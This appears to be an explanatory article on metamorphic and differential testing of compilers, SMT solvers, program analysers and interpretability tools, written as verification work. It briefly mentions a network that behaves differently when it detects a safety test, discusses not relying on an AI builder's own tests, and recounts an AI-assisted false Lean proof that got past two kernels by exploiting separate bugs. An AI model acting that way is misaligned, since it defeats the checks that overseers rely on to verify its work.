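# Metamorphic and Differential Testing of Analysis Tools Without a Test Oracle

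## What to do when nobody knows the right output

Metamorphic testing and differential testing can find faults in a program when nobody knows what its output should be. Ordinary software testing compares the output with an expected answer, but that answer is often unavailable for a compiler, a theorem prover or a tool that inspects the inside of a neural network. The tester can instead compare outputs with one another, by running several programs on the same input (differential testing) or one program on several inputs whose relation is known (metamorphic testing). Software engineers described both methods in papers published in 1998, and researchers have since applied them to neural networks.

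### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is any way to decide whether a program's output on a given input is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with bringing the term into software testing in 1978. The testing blog DevelopSense quotes a slightly later text in which Howden asks for an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". He accepted a table, values worked out by hand, or an informal description of what the program should do.

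Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function. It takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false, though it gives no verdict for some records. They also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which gives the right verdict in every case but is available only for trivial programs.

The *oracle problem* is the lack of a usable test oracle, because the right output is unknown or takes too much work to determine. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs described the difficult cases as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Often, though, the right output can be determined, but only with too much work. For example, it is easy to check that a route through a large road network uses real roads, but confirming that no shorter route exists more or less requires solving the problem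 again.

Weyuker also pointed out, as DevelopSense quotes her, that a tester can frequently tell that a result is wrong "without actually knowing the correct answer". For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for one has a fault. This check would miss most wrong answers, but it doesn't require a list of correct cosines.

Much of the later research looks for better checks of this sort. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317, the oracle was a formal specification. In another 245, it came from another available source, such as an older version of the program. Metamorphic and differential testing belong to this second group. Another 76 publications relied on obvious signs of trouble such as crashes, and the remaining 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle.

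### One sine, computed twice

Suppose a programmer has written a routine that computes sines to 100 significant figures, and a tester tries it on 1.234 (in radians). The tester has no independent source for those 100 digits. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester runs the routine again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.907593, and checks that the two outputs agree.

The number 1.234 is the *source test*, the original input. The number π − 1.234 is the *follow-up test*, which the tester derives by transforming the original input. The identity is the *metamorphic relation*, a property that links the correct outputs for two or more related inputs and that a tester can check without knowing any of those outputs. The check has to allow for rounding, because π has no finite decimal expansion and the follow-up input is therefore slightly off.

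Three versions of the routine, here to six decimal places, give an idea of what the comparison can and cannot detect.

| Routine | Output for 1.234 | Output for π − 1.234 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.943818 | 0.943818 | Yes |
| Uses only x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 | 0.944665 | 0.961164 | No |
| Multiplies every correct value by 1.01 | 0.953256 | 0.953256 | Yes |

The polynomial in the middle row is the start of the standard series for sine, cut off too early. Its error grows with x, so the two outputs differ, which proves there is a fault. The difference does not show which output is wrong. In this case both are, the output for 1.234 by less than a thousandth and the other by about 0.017.

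The routine in the bottom row is wrong nearly everywhere but still passes, because the fault affects both runs equally. A different relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, exposes the fault because this routine gives 1.0201 for the left side. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything correct, and sound if it accepts only what is correct. Rounding aside, a true metamorphic relation always yields a complete oracle but hardly ever a sound one.

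Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, came to the method from a complaint about waste. Testers kept the tests that revealed errors and lost interest in the ones that passed, as if a passed test had nothing more to offer. The three authors assumed instead that the program was still faulty, and built new tests out of the old input and its apparently correct output. (The terms "metamorphic relation" and "follow-up test" are later.)

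Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that solves simultaneous linear equations but has a fault in how it picks the coefficient to divide by at each step. For three equations in three unknowns, it returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), so substituting these values back into the equations would not have revealed the fault. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reported that there was none.

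Their shortest-path program had a different bug. It overwrote the best distance found so far instead of keeping the smaller of the old and new distances. In a small graph where every road runs both ways, it returned a distance of 34 from node c to node a. If 34 were correct, the distance from a to c would also be 34, and the shortest distances for the two legs of a shortest route would add up to 34. Running the program from a to c, and on each leg separately, revealed the error.

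Relations need not concern numbers, which will matter for tools that output a list or a diagram. Barr and colleagues describe work on search engines with the relation that a search for pages matching either of two queries should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them.

In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same input to several tools that should agree and investigates every disagreement. If the tester is right that they should agree, a disagreement means that at least one tool is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Before differential testing had its name, Davis and Weyuker proposed the "pseudo-oracle", a second version of a program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another language, so that a tester can compare the two versions' outputs.

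### What an analysis tool can get wrong

An analysis tool is a program that takes an artefact, such as a piece of code, a logical formula or a trained network, and outputs a claim about it. For example, a program verifier may report that some code never divides by zero, and a solver may report that a set of constraints has no solution. Compilers fit this definition less neatly because they output a translation, but every translation carries an implicit claim that the new program does what the old one did.

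Such a tool can fail in two ways. It can accept a false claim, as when a verifier passes code that divides by zero. In verifiers, solvers and proof checkers, a fault that causes this is called a *soundness bug*. The tool can also reject or miss a true claim, by raising an alarm over harmless code or giving up on safe code. The two failures are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm annoys the person who investigates it and finds nothing, but nobody investigates when the tool wrongly reports that code is safe.

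An *interpretability tool* is software that takes a trained network and reports which parts, features or inputs produce its behaviour. Like other analysis tools, it can name a part that plays no role or leave out a part that does. If a network behaves differently when it detects a safety test, a report that leaves out the part that detects the test can wrongly reassure someone checking for that behaviour.

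### Three kinds of interpretability tool

These tools examine neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input.

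Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds something back, so that at the end, in the usual design, the stream is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector for the token + everything the layers have added

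Part of what the layers add comes from *attention heads*. A head at one position scores each position it can read from, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The rest comes from blocks that process each position separately. The network then converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

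**Input attribution** scores each piece of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the sentence "the film was not good", a tool might delete one word at a time and record how much the network's rating of the film changes. Other tools use calculus to measure how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

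A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) works on activations. It is a separate, smaller model that someone trains to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the dictionary's directions, which are the same for all inputs. The f's are their strengths for this input, and nearly all of them are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation closely while using few directions. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for something a person can recognise, perhaps legal language or a negation, and they look for its meaning by reading the texts on which it is strongly active. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs on networks with billions of weights, and that the largest dictionaries had millions of features.

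**Circuit discovery** looks for the small set of components that carries out one behaviour. In a much-studied example, a language model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The tool replaces one attention head's output with its output on a different sentence, then measures whether the model's preference for "Mary" remains. If it does, the head was probably not needed, although the network may contain a spare head that takes over when the usual one is disabled. Repeating this over all heads and other components, or over the connections between them, leaves a candidate circuit.

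None of the three has a test oracle for an ordinary trained network, because nobody designed the mechanism that the tool is supposed to find. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Someone who already knew which heads produce "Mary" would not need the tool, so it is a non-testable program in Weyuker's sense. Observing the network's behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because two networks can compute identical outputs in quite different ways.

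It is sometimes unclear whether a single right answer exists. Deleting a word and measuring a rate of change capture different senses of the word's importance, so two correct tools can rank the same words differently. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failure modes of SAEs, so one SAE's dictionary is a poor reference for checking another's. They also find that people often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible. This is a weak test because a wrong explanation can look plausible too.

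### When the builder's word does not count

Suppose an AI system has written a circuit-discovery tool and delivers it with a passing test suite and a clear explanation of why the tool is correct. The recipient wants evidence that does not depend on trusting the builder. The explanation depends on that trust, and so does the test suite if the builder chose the tests and filled in the expected answers. Even an honest builder might misunderstand what a circuit is, and the same mistake would then be in both the tool and the tests, so the tests would pass.

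*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a large language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. Just over half of these oracles reached their verdicts without any specification. Mughal and Bilal ask what evidence one could cite to defend such a verdict. In some of the systems they reviewed, one model writes several versions of a program, and the system takes the output they agree on as the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal rank this below comparing existing implementations, and rank both below using an independently developed reference. They present the ranking as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates. Still, it is hard to see how the ranking could be wrong, since one model can repeat the same misunderstanding in every version it writes.

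A metamorphic relation gives the recipient a better basis for checking the tool. Anyone can look up the identity for the sine, and it holds no matter who wrote the routine. Networks have identities too. If the neurons in a layer are renumbered and the weights are moved to match, the network computes exactly what it did before, so a tool's report should change only in the numbering. The recipient can prove this on paper, choose a network that the builder has never seen, and run the tool on the original and renumbered versions.

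The work goes in this order:

1. Choose what to compare. If other tools do the same job and come from different builders, run them all on the same input. If there are none, compare the tool with itself across related inputs.
2. Derive the relations and write down why each must hold. This is mostly handwork; Barr and colleagues call automating it the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.
3. Make the follow-up inputs. For a compiler these are altered programs. For an interpretability tool they are altered networks, either rewritten so that the output stays the same for every input or edited so that the mechanism changes in a way the tester knows beforehand.
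4. Decide how much disagreement to tolerate, before seeing the results. Reports from interpretability tools seldom match to the last digit even when nothing is wrong.
5. Run the tests on tools that somebody has broken on purpose. A tool that returns the same report for every network will satisfy any relation that asks only for unchanged output, so a suite made up of such relations would pass it.
6. Read the result. After a failure, find out whether the fault lies in the tool, in the relation or in the code that made the follow-up input. After a pass, work out which faults the tests could have revealed.

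## Running several tools on the same input

The term "differential testing" comes from William McKeeman's 1998 article *Differential Testing for Software*, about testing C compilers at the computer maker Digital. McKeeman had no record of what a randomly generated program should print, so he ran each one through several compilers. Someone investigated whenever the results differed or a compiler crashed or never finished.

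Testers still follow much the same procedure:

1. Generate inputs that have one defined meaning, so that all correct tools must agree on them.
2. Run every tool on each input.
3. Compare the outputs, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the wording of a message.
4. Shrink any input that causes a disagreement to the smallest one that still causes it.
5. Decide which tool is wrong.

A poorly designed input generator either never reaches the parts of a tool worth testing or produces disagreements that don't point to a bug. McKeeman graded his inputs on seven levels. The lowest is a string of random characters, which tests little besides the code that splits text into words. A program with correct grammar gets only as far as the type checker. To test the translation itself, the generator has to produce programs that follow C's rules both at compile time and at run time.

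A random program that exposes a bug may be thousands of lines long, which is too long for a compiler developer to read, so it needs to be shrunk. A reducer deletes a piece, runs the compilers again and keeps the deletion if their outputs still differ. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more. Often a dozen lines remain, and a developer can work out from the language standard what the program should do.

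### Keeping undefined behaviour out

Two compilers can produce different outputs from the same C program without either having a bug, because some C programs have no right output. An example is a function that takes a signed integer x and returns 1 if x + 1 > x and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 for nearly every x, but if x is the largest number its type can hold, x + 1 overflows, and the C standard then places no requirement on what the program does. A compiler that simply performs the addition usually gets a large negative number, so the function returns 0. A compiler that optimises may assume that overflow never happens and reduce the whole function to "return 1".

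This is *undefined behaviour*, and the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of it. The standard also lists 52 kinds of "unspecified" behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several results, for example by evaluating a function's arguments in any order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates C programs that avoid both. Csmith prevents some cases when it writes the program, such as by giving every variable an initial value. It prevents others with checks that run inside the program. For example, a small function handles each addition that might overflow, and returns a safe value if it would. Every program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so two compilers can be compared by checking whether the checksums match.

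Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others into wrong code. CompCert, a compiler whose central stages have been mathematically proved correct, did much better. Csmith found faults in its unproved parts but did not make the newest version produce wrong code in about six years of processor time.

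Shrinking a program can reintroduce undefined behaviour. If the reducer deletes the line that initialises a variable, the compilers may well still disagree, though no longer because of a compiler bug, and the reducer will keep the deletion. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, therefore checked programs for undefined behaviour while shrinking them.

### Program analysers and solvers

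A program analyser gives the tester only a verdict, unlike a compiler, which produces a program that can be run. To get verdicts worth comparing, Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018) started from correct C programs without assertions (statements that a condition holds at a given point) in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*. Their tool, α-Diff, inserts an assertion that some expression never equals a particular number, then gives the altered program to every analyser. An analyser can return *safe* (the assertion cannot fail), *unsafe* (it can) or *unknown*, usually because it ran out of time.

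If most analysers return "unsafe" and one returns "safe", α-Diff flags that one for a possible soundness bug. If most return "safe" and a few return "unsafe", it flags the few for possible false alarms. α-Diff ranks a suspected fault higher when more analysers return the opposite verdict. Klinger and colleagues ran six well-established analysers on about 26,000 programs and found faults in four of them.

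α-Diff inserted the assertion that i is never 13 into a program whose loop counts i from 0 to 100,000. The assertion fails, but the analyser SMACK reported that the program was safe. SMACK's developers explained that it looked for large constants in programs from a verification competition and replaced them with small ones to save time. In this case it replaced 100,000 with 10, so i never reached 13. The same shortcut also caused a false alarm. After the loop, i is 100,000, but SMACK treated it as 10 and reported that the assertion "i is not 10" could fail. The shortcut was made to suit the competition's own programs, so they were unlikely to expose it, but the newly inserted assertions did.

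A majority can be wrong, and α-Diff has a second rule that doesn't depend on voting. One of the six analysers, CBMC, follows a program's possible runs exactly, but only up to a limit. If it finds a failing run, that run is real (unless CBMC has a bug), and any analyser that reported the program safe is wrong, even if all five of the others did. If CBMC finds nothing, it may have stopped too early. On the loop with i and 13, it ran out of time and returned unknown, which does not count as support for SMACK.

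The same asymmetry helps with SMT solvers. An SMT solver takes a logical formula (about integers or strings, for example) and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. If one solver answers "satisfiable" with x = 3 and another answers "unsatisfiable", the tester can often settle the disagreement by substituting 3 for x, without a third solver. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no values to substitute, so a second solver is much more useful for checking it.

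*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) tested two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, with some help from a language model. Earlier tools had used such models to write whole formulas, about half of which were invalid. Once4All instead used the model to summarise the grammar of each area of logic from the solvers' documentation, and to write small programs that generate expressions in that grammar. It tried 20 sample expressions from each generator and sent the solvers' error messages back to the model for up to ten rounds of repair. It then tested the solvers without further use of the model, by removing small pieces from existing formulas, filling the gaps with generated expressions and giving the results to the solvers.

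The group reported 45 bugs, of which the solvers' developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. One cvc5 bug appeared only when the formula contained a quantifier ("there exists an integer f such that ...") that barely affected the formula's meaning. Keeping the skeletons of real formulas makes such combinations more likely.

Once4All's design is sensible for a tester who doesn't trust the language model, because the model helps choose the solvers' inputs but isn't used to judge their answers. If the model writes a poor generator, the tester wastes time or misses bugs, but the generator cannot make a wrong answer right. Comparing answers requires a second solver that supports the same features. Where there is only one, a tester can derive related inputs for it, as equivalence modulo inputs does for compilers and semantic fusion does for solvers.

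### Testing a new compiler against an old one

The tools in a comparison need not be of equal quality. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions. At first the copies worked through test suites made of many small programs, and each could fix a different failure. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because it is one enormous program, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

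Carlini treated GCC, a long-established compiler, as a known-good reference. Two correct compilers can turn the same file into quite different machine code, so their output can't be compared directly, but the files they produce have to work together. Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. Each copy of Claude could then work on a different bug.

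Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. Random splits are bad at finding these bugs. If the new compiler gets a tenth of the files in each trial, it gets any given file about once in ten trials, but any given pair only about once in a hundred. Carlini had to search for the pairs with *delta debugging*, which systematically narrows a failure down to the parts that cause it.

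The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor, though for one it called GCC to produce some of the start-up code. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites but couldn't build some projects. GCC and the script both came from outside the model, so this evidence doesn't rely on Claude's account of its own work. However, it covers only the programs that Carlini and the agents tried, and Carlini warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

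### What agreement is worth

Most of the time the tools agree. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly accept 1% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share that both accept is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose the two verifiers share half their errors, so both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. Their remaining errors overlap only by chance, which adds almost nothing to that 0.5%. Out of a million false claims, one verifier accepts 10,000. Adding a second, independent verifier would reduce this to 100, but adding one that shares half its errors with the first reduces it only to about 5,000.

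John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers of safety-critical systems were interested in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's output. In the experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference version.

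Knight and Leveson report that the programs were individually very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. This happened on 1,255 of the million inputs. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the code to find out why programs failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so programs can fail together without sharing a bug.

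Eckhardt and Lee had explained this mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Even if two programmers never communicate, the chance that both their versions fail on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if the versions fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise joint failures are more common than they would be under independence. For example, suppose that half of all programmers get 2% of inputs wrong, and that nobody gets the rest wrong. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs on average, and two versions fail together on 0.5 × 0.5 × 2% = 0.5%. This is the same rate as for the verifiers with shared errors, even though no one copied anything here.

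Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining that their work had been described inaccurately. One reasonable objection is that the method can do better than giving programmers a single specification with no instruction to make their versions differ. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules that isolate the teams and requirements meant to make their versions differ. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model gives this objection some support. If two teams use different methods and find different inputs hard, their versions can fail together less often than if they failed independently.

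Still, anyone who claims independence has to prove it, which is hard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption for extremely reliable software. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs, so a tester would need several hundred million runs to check the prediction. A second version is still useful, because even in the bad case above it catches half of the first one's errors.

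Comparing several tools on the same input seems to work well for compilers. Yang and colleagues knew of Knight and Leveson's result, but in their testing they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspected this was because most of the bugs are in stages that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. It isn't clear how useful these versions are as checks on one another. If the versions a model writes tend to fail on the same inputs, Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies fully. That is a good reason to give agreement among versions written by one model a low ranking, as Mughal and Bilal do.

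### A false proof that passed two checkers

All of these figures treat the false claims as a random sample. They don't cover claims that someone builds to get accepted, as happened with the proof assistant Lean in July 2026. Lean users can write a proof with as much automation as they like, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Other programmers have written their own kernels. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) gave the usual argument for having several kernels, that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

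On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted this, but Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, and the corrected release is dated the same day.

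The developers also wrote a postmortem, which traces the false proof to two unrelated bugs. The forum user skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The official kernel's bug concerned definitions of data types. A definition may mention the new type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the inner mention with an auxiliary type that it generates. If the auxiliary type did not use a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter and never checked what had been supplied for it. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because the part of Lean that reads such code does make that check. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

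Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a separate bug in *projections*, expressions that take one field out of a record. A projection names the type of record it expects, and nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof put a faulty projection, which the old version of nanoda accepted, in the place the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan made his report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

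In November 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* covered an announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, roughly 17 million lines of Lean code that no human could read through. One reason it gave for trusting Lean was that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That was also true of the two bugs behind the Collatz disproof, but an attacker only needs one input that both kernels wrongly accept, even if each accepts it because of a different bug.

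Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of false claims, and their errors are fully independent. A random false claim has one chance in 10,000 of passing both, but a search that tries 50,000 varied claims and keeps whatever passes will succeed more than 99% of the time. A search that gets each checker's verdict separately needs about 100 tries to get past the first checker. If it can keep the trick that worked while varying the rest of the claim, it needs about 100 more for the second, or 200 in all. A third checker would add only another 100 tries to this search, whereas it would multiply the number needed by a search without separate verdicts by 100. The tricks did combine in the Lean case, because one bug left a hole and the other determined what could go into it.

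People drew different lessons about adding checkers. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) concludes that independent rechecking was not sufficient against this flaw. It also quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, on AI systems that exploit kernel bugs: "This is going to keep happening." The postmortem, in the passage that skybrian quotes, concludes that independent checking "still works", because the attack needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users need current versions of both. The developers seem right if "works" means making an attack harder, not impossible.

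They also promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers. Lean's August release notes give some evidence for this policy. They list several more soundness fixes. Two of the bugs, including the one from the Collatz disproof, could defeat Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

An extra checker helps less if its code is derived from the first checker's. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean as an independent reimplementation, but its handling of data types was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same files, describes it on the page *Checker "lean4lean"* as "not really an independent implementation". The paper explains that such bugs survive because they tend to occur where "the developer did not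 even consider the error condition", and someone who ports the code faithfully will not consider it either.

The arena has since made the disproof a permanent test. On Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 checkers reject the bad proof. An old release of the official kernel and a program called parse-only, which presumably doesn't check proofs at all, accept it. The other two neither accept nor reject it. Lean4lean now rejects it, so the results don't show how many checkers would have caught the disproof in July. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay about a bet on whether an AI-written false proof will deceive experts, includes one author's hope that enough diverse kernels will make it intractable to get past them all. That hope is more plausible if the attacker can't try out every kernel beforehand.

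### When two interpretability tools should agree

It is often unclear whether interpretability tools should agree with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. Their measures included how many top-ranked features two methods shared and whether the methods ranked them in the same order. Practitioners told the researchers they had met this problem in their own work, and many resolved it by rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method.

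A small example shows why such a disagreement need not reveal a bug. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and computes

f(a, b) = 5 × min(a, 1) + b,

where min(a, 1) is the smaller of a and 1. At a = 3 and b = 2 the output is 7. Here are the scores from two simple attribution methods:

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the output changes with the input | 0 | 1 |
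| Drop in the output when the input becomes 0 | 5 | 2 |

Increasing *a* slightly has no effect on the output, because *a* is already past the point where further increases matter. Removing *a* lowers the output by 5. The methods therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders, even though all four numbers are correct. Taking a vote among attribution methods makes no sense here, because they measure different things.

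Two tools are suitable for differential testing if they share a specification, meaning that one definition fixes the answer for both. Two implementations of the same method are the obvious case, but the method's name may not specify every detail that affects the result. *Integrated gradients*, a widely used attribution method, follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, averages the output's rate of change with respect to each variable along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that variable moved. From a baseline of (0, 0), the exact scores in the example are 5 for a and 2 for b. Programs approximate the average by sampling points on the line. With four equal steps, a program that samples the start of each step gives 7.5 for a, while one that samples the middle gives 3.75. With 1,000 steps, they give 5.01 and 4.995. The difference at four steps comes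 from the approximation, but someone comparing the two programs could easily mistake it for a bug.

Before comparing attribution tools, a tester has to fix the baseline, the number of steps and the output to explain, such as a word's probability or the raw score from which the network computes it. In circuit discovery, two programs that replace an attention head's output with its output on another sentence should agree up to rounding if they use the same replacement sentence and measure the preference for "Mary" in the same way. A program that replaces the head's output with zeros measures a different effect. For sparse autoencoders, two programs that apply the same trained dictionary to the same activations should report the same feature strengths, but dictionaries from separate training runs need not match.

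When an AI system builds a fast tool that approximates a quantity, the recipient can sometimes test it against a slower program that computes the quantity exactly. *Shapley values*, for example, score an input by its average effect when it joins every possible subset of the other inputs. Ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, so a short program can go through them all. The recipient can write that program from the published definition, without looking at the builder's code, and compare its results with the tool's on small networks. Both programs must treat absent inputs the same way, and the comparison should allow for some approximation error in the fast tool.

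The recipient's program is independent only in its own code. If both programs use the same library to run the network and compute its rates of change, a bug in that library can make both produce the same wrong answer.

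## Metamorphic relations for compilers, solvers and verifiers

Metamorphic testing needs only one tool, so testers can use it even when no second tool exists or the second shares a library with the first. But they have to know how the tool's outputs on related inputs must compare, which they work out from what the outputs mean. For example, a compiled program must do what its source code does, so if two source programs print the same thing on some input, their compiled versions must also print the same thing on that input.

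### Deleting code that never runs

A program usually skips some of its code when it runs on one input, but a compiler can't skip that code because its translation has to work for every input. Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su used this difference to test compilers in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). Two programs are *equivalent modulo an input* if they give the same output on that input, whatever they do on others.

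The following C program reads a number n and adds up the whole numbers below n, but treats those above 5 differently.

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
  int n, s = 0;
  scanf("%d", &n);
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (i > 5) { s = s - 2 * i; }
    s = s + i;
  }
  printf("%d\n", s);
}
```

A tester can use it to check a compiler in three steps:

1. Run the program on one input and record which statements run. On input 4, i takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the program never reaches the statement in braces on the sixth line. It prints 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.
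2. Change only code that did not run. The tester might delete the statement in braces, or replace 2 * i with 9 * i.
3. Compile each variant, run it on input 4 and check that it also prints 6.

The variants are equivalent to the original only for inputs up to 6, where the program never reaches the altered statement. On input 8, the original prints 2, but the variant with empty braces prints 28.

Deleting a statement that never runs can change what the compiler does. With the braces empty, the loop only adds up the numbers below n, and an optimising compiler may replace it with the formula n(n − 1)/2, which it can't do for the original program. The two versions therefore exercise different parts of the compiler, but on input 4 both must print 6.

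The original program must not trigger undefined behaviour on the chosen input or depend on anything that varies between runs, such as the time of day. If it meets these conditions, so do the variants, because they execute the same statements. Shrinking a test program, however, can break these conditions.

Le, Afshari and Su's tool, Orion, deleted unexecuted statements at random. In eleven months it led to 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, most of them for silently generating wrong code. The method can also use Csmith's programs as source tests, so it can complement random program generation.

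### Joining two formulas

Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su found a relation for SMT solvers in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020). It starts from two formulas that share no variables and have the same known answer. For example, both of these are satisfiable over the integers:

- x × x = 16 and x > 0, which is true for x = 4
- y > 10 and y < 12, which is true for y = 11

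Now define a new variable, z = x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x. The tester joins the two formulas with "and", then replaces some occurrences of x by z − y and some occurrences of y by z − x:

x × (z − y) = 16 and x > 0 and z − x > 10 and y < 12

The new formula must be satisfiable, because x = 4, y = 11 and z = 15 make every part true. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas, since the tester can take a solution of each and set z to x + y. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is therefore wrong. A correct solver may return different values, such as x = 1, y = 4 and z = 20, because the new formula has solutions that the original formulas did not.

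Without the replacements, a solver could deal with x and y separately. The replacements make the two halves depend on each other, so the solver has to reason about a combination that probably isn't in any test suite.

Two unsatisfiable formulas need a different construction. Take "x > 5 and x < 3" and "y > 0 and y < 0". The tester joins them with "or" and adds the definition of z as a further condition:

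((z − y > 5 and x < 3) or (z − x > 0 and y < 0)) and z = x + y

The definition forces z − y to equal x and z − x to equal y, so both halves are still impossible. Without the definition, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 10 would satisfy the first half, and "satisfiable" would be the right answer. Joining the halves with "or" makes the test harder, because with "and" a solver could refute either half and ignore the other.

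The two versions of the test catch errors with different consequences. A program verifier typically uses a solver to check whether any input makes the program fail, and treats "unsatisfiable" as proof that none does. If that answer is wrong, the verifier accepts faulty code. Joining satisfiable formulas tests for this error, while joining unsatisfiable ones tests for a wrong "satisfiable", which is more likely to cause a false alarm.

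In four months of testing, the group's tool YinYang found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5), including 29 soundness bugs. Unlike Once4All, semantic fusion can test a feature that only one solver supports, as long as the tester can write formulas with known answers for it.

### Rewriting a program without changing its meaning

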